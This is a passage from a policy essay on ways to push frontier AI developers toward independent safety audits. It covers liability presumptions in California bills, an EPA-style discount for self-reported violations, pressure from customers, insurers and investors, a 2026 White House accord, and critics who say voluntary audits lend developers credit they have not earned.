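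Dropping the stronger protection was reasonable. A developer would have chosen its own certifier, so a complete defense would have rewarded it for finding a lenient one. It would also have kept injured people from recovering damages from the developer when the certifier made a mistake. BSA, the software trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent and credible.

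A presumption might be worth reviving on stricter terms. The state could require that an independent body assign the verifier, and that the developer publish the report and fix any serious problems before the presumption applies. Developers would then have to disclose safety information to get the protection. Another California law, AB 316, makes evidence of care more valuable to them. It stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously but, according to CalMatters' copy of the law, preserves other defenses, including evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable.

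Nobody knows yet how many developers would commission an audit in exchange for lighter liability, because California never put the stronger versions into effect.

### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own environmental violations.

An EPA penalty generally has two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back what the company gained by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions of the EPA's audit policy pays none of the gravity part. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic process, such as a regular audit, the EPA reduces the gravity part by 75%. The EPA can still collect the economic gain in either case, so a company can't profit by breaking the law and then confessing.

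The conditions are meant to reward companies for information the government didn't already have. A company must report within 21 days, before the EPA would have found the violation itself, and can't get credit for problems it discovered through legally required monitoring. It must also correct the violation and prevent it from happening again. As further incentives, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, the EPA won't recommend criminal prosecution and won't routinely ask for audit reports that might lead to an investigation.

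*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators moved enforcement away from these companies, apparently with good reason. However, an earlier working paper by Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these benefits only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a history of problems. Self-reporting may therefore be more useful for identifying companies that are already careful than for improving the rest.

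Companies have also tended to use the EPA's policy to disclose violations of reporting rules rather than more serious emissions problems. Researchers disagree about whether inspections make companies more likely to disclose violations, but a simple calculation shows why the fear of being caught should matter.

Suppose an AI developer publishes a misleading risk assessment and later discovers the error. The full penalty would be $3 million, with $2 million for the gravity of the violation and $1 million for what the developer saved by skipping tests. If the developer reported the error and met all nine conditions, it would owe up to $1 million. If it lacked only a systematic process for finding errors, it would owe up to $1.5 million. If it stayed silent and had a 20% chance of getting caught, its expected penalty would be $600,000. Even with the largest reduction, reporting would be cheaper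 than silence only if the chance of getting caught exceeded one in three.

An AI version of the policy would therefore need regulators who can find concealed problems on their own. It should also require the developer to publish a correction, because customers and researchers may not learn of a problem that the developer confesses only to a regulator. And it should exclude incident reports that SB 53 already requires, or developers would get a discount for obeying the law.

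### Customers, insurers and investors

Miles Brundage thinks market pressure could make developers hire auditors (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage led the paper on frontier AI auditing and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, to promote such audits.

**Customers** could refuse to buy a model that hasn't been audited. Business customers of cloud services already routinely ask for an outside auditor's report on a supplier's security controls, and the US government requires an independent assessment of many of the cloud products it buys. A bank or a health ministry could put the same condition in an AI contract. But suppliers usually show these security reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so customers' demands may produce more evidence without making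 much of it public.

**Insurers** could demand an audit before they cover a developer, or a company that depends on its models. Fire insurers did something similar when they supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s. Because they paid for fire damage, they had a direct interest in accurate results. AI insurers have much less data on past losses, and the largest developers may be rich enough to do without insurance. Brundage told Kahn that insurers are moving quickly, and one specialist, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to Brundage's institute. That shows interest in audits, but not that any frontier developer has accepted one to get a policy.

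**Investors** have a reason to ask for audits because an accident could destroy much of the value of their investment. Kahn adds that a publicly traded developer could face shareholder lawsuits if its share price fell after an accident and it had not hired auditors. This pressure may grow as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. It is the least predictable of the three pressures, since investors who fear a fall in the share price may prefer to keep bad findings private.

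Pressure from customers, insurers or investors works only if they are willing to stop dealing with a developer that refuses an audit. If only two or three companies sell the best models, a customer that insists on an audit may have no other supplier to turn to. Governments are better placed to insist because they buy on a large scale and can set a single rule for every department.

### Public pressure and the White House Accord

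Developers made most of their recent promises, including those about embedded evaluations, after the 2026 incidents became public. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the four commitments. Each company will:

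1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into systems
2. give an internal team responsibility for checking that these controls work
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

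Sending reports to the board would make it harder for managers to hide a warning. But none of the four commitments mentions publishing the reports, and each company can pick its own auditor. The companies also have no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology.

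Basu's description is harsh but mostly fair. Still, a public promise gives journalists and politicians something specific to check. If one of the six companies has no outside auditor a year from now, it will have trouble explaining why. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they will find it awkward to oppose a law that requires the same audits.

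The threat of stricter rules probably adds to the pressure to cooperate. On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring forward the criteria for state-designated verifiers to May 2027. According to Mondaq, he also asked for recommendations on placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch". A developer that already has credible evaluators on site can argue that it doesn't need officials to choose them.

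The incidents, the threat of regulation and the companies' plans to sell shares all came within a few months of one another, so their effects are impossible to separate. Public pressure's main weakness is that it depends on people already knowing about a problem. The Hugging Face attack had a victim that could report it, but a failure that stayed inside a developer's own systems might never become news.

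### Why developers still set limits

Developers that want outside review still worry about trade secrets and security. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the information they need. It also notes that repeating a developer's tests exactly may be impossible if the methods rely on trade secrets, and that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality.

These are good reasons to choose evaluators carefully and control how they handle secrets, but weaker reasons to let the developer decide what counts as the minimum, because someone who hasn't seen the records can't easily argue that they matter. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules would give evaluators more access. According to the Assembly analysis, they would get an unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report. They couldn't disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but could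 generally publish anything else, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

Developers also use outside experts for different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between experts who check a developer's tests, those who run their own, and those who add skills the company's staff lack. Only the first two provide an independent check on the developer's claims. The forum allows a developer's own employees to take part in running the separate tests if they are independent enough of the team that did the original ones. Such a review may find real problems, but a developer shouldn't present it to the public as outside scrutiny.

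### Do voluntary audits lend unearned credibility?

Some critics think that evaluators do more harm than good by cooperating on these terms. In their view, a developer that advertises its outside evaluators looks responsible, although nothing obliges it to act on what they find. Politicians may then feel less need to regulate. The critics also object that this kind of testing lets the developer continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that the model is safe.

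The history of these evaluations gives the critics some support. Years before its current agreements, METR had to correct people who believed it had audited GPT-4 and Claude, and who therefore gave the developers credit they hadn't earned. METR described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations that didn't provide meaningful oversight. It hadn't tested the final version of GPT-4, and a nondisclosure agreement left it with no right to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would affect the release.

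The argument is less convincing as a reason to stop evaluating altogether. Laws such as Illinois's annual audit requirement depend on people who already know how to examine a frontier model, and most of them learn through voluntary work. That work has also let evaluators publish findings that developers would have preferred to keep quiet. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research, which the public could otherwise have judged only from Anthropic's own account.

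Whether an evaluation deserves credit depends on what the evaluator could see, what it could publish and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Developers that mention an outside evaluation in a system card should also state all three there. Evaluators could help by refusing to let developers call a short test an audit.

Evaluators should also insist on the right to announce, without revealing anything confidential, that a developer has ended an engagement or refused a request for access. A developer could then no longer punish a bad report by quietly ending the engagement. Customers and officials would learn that it had turned an evaluator away, and could draw their own conclusions if it didn't explain why.
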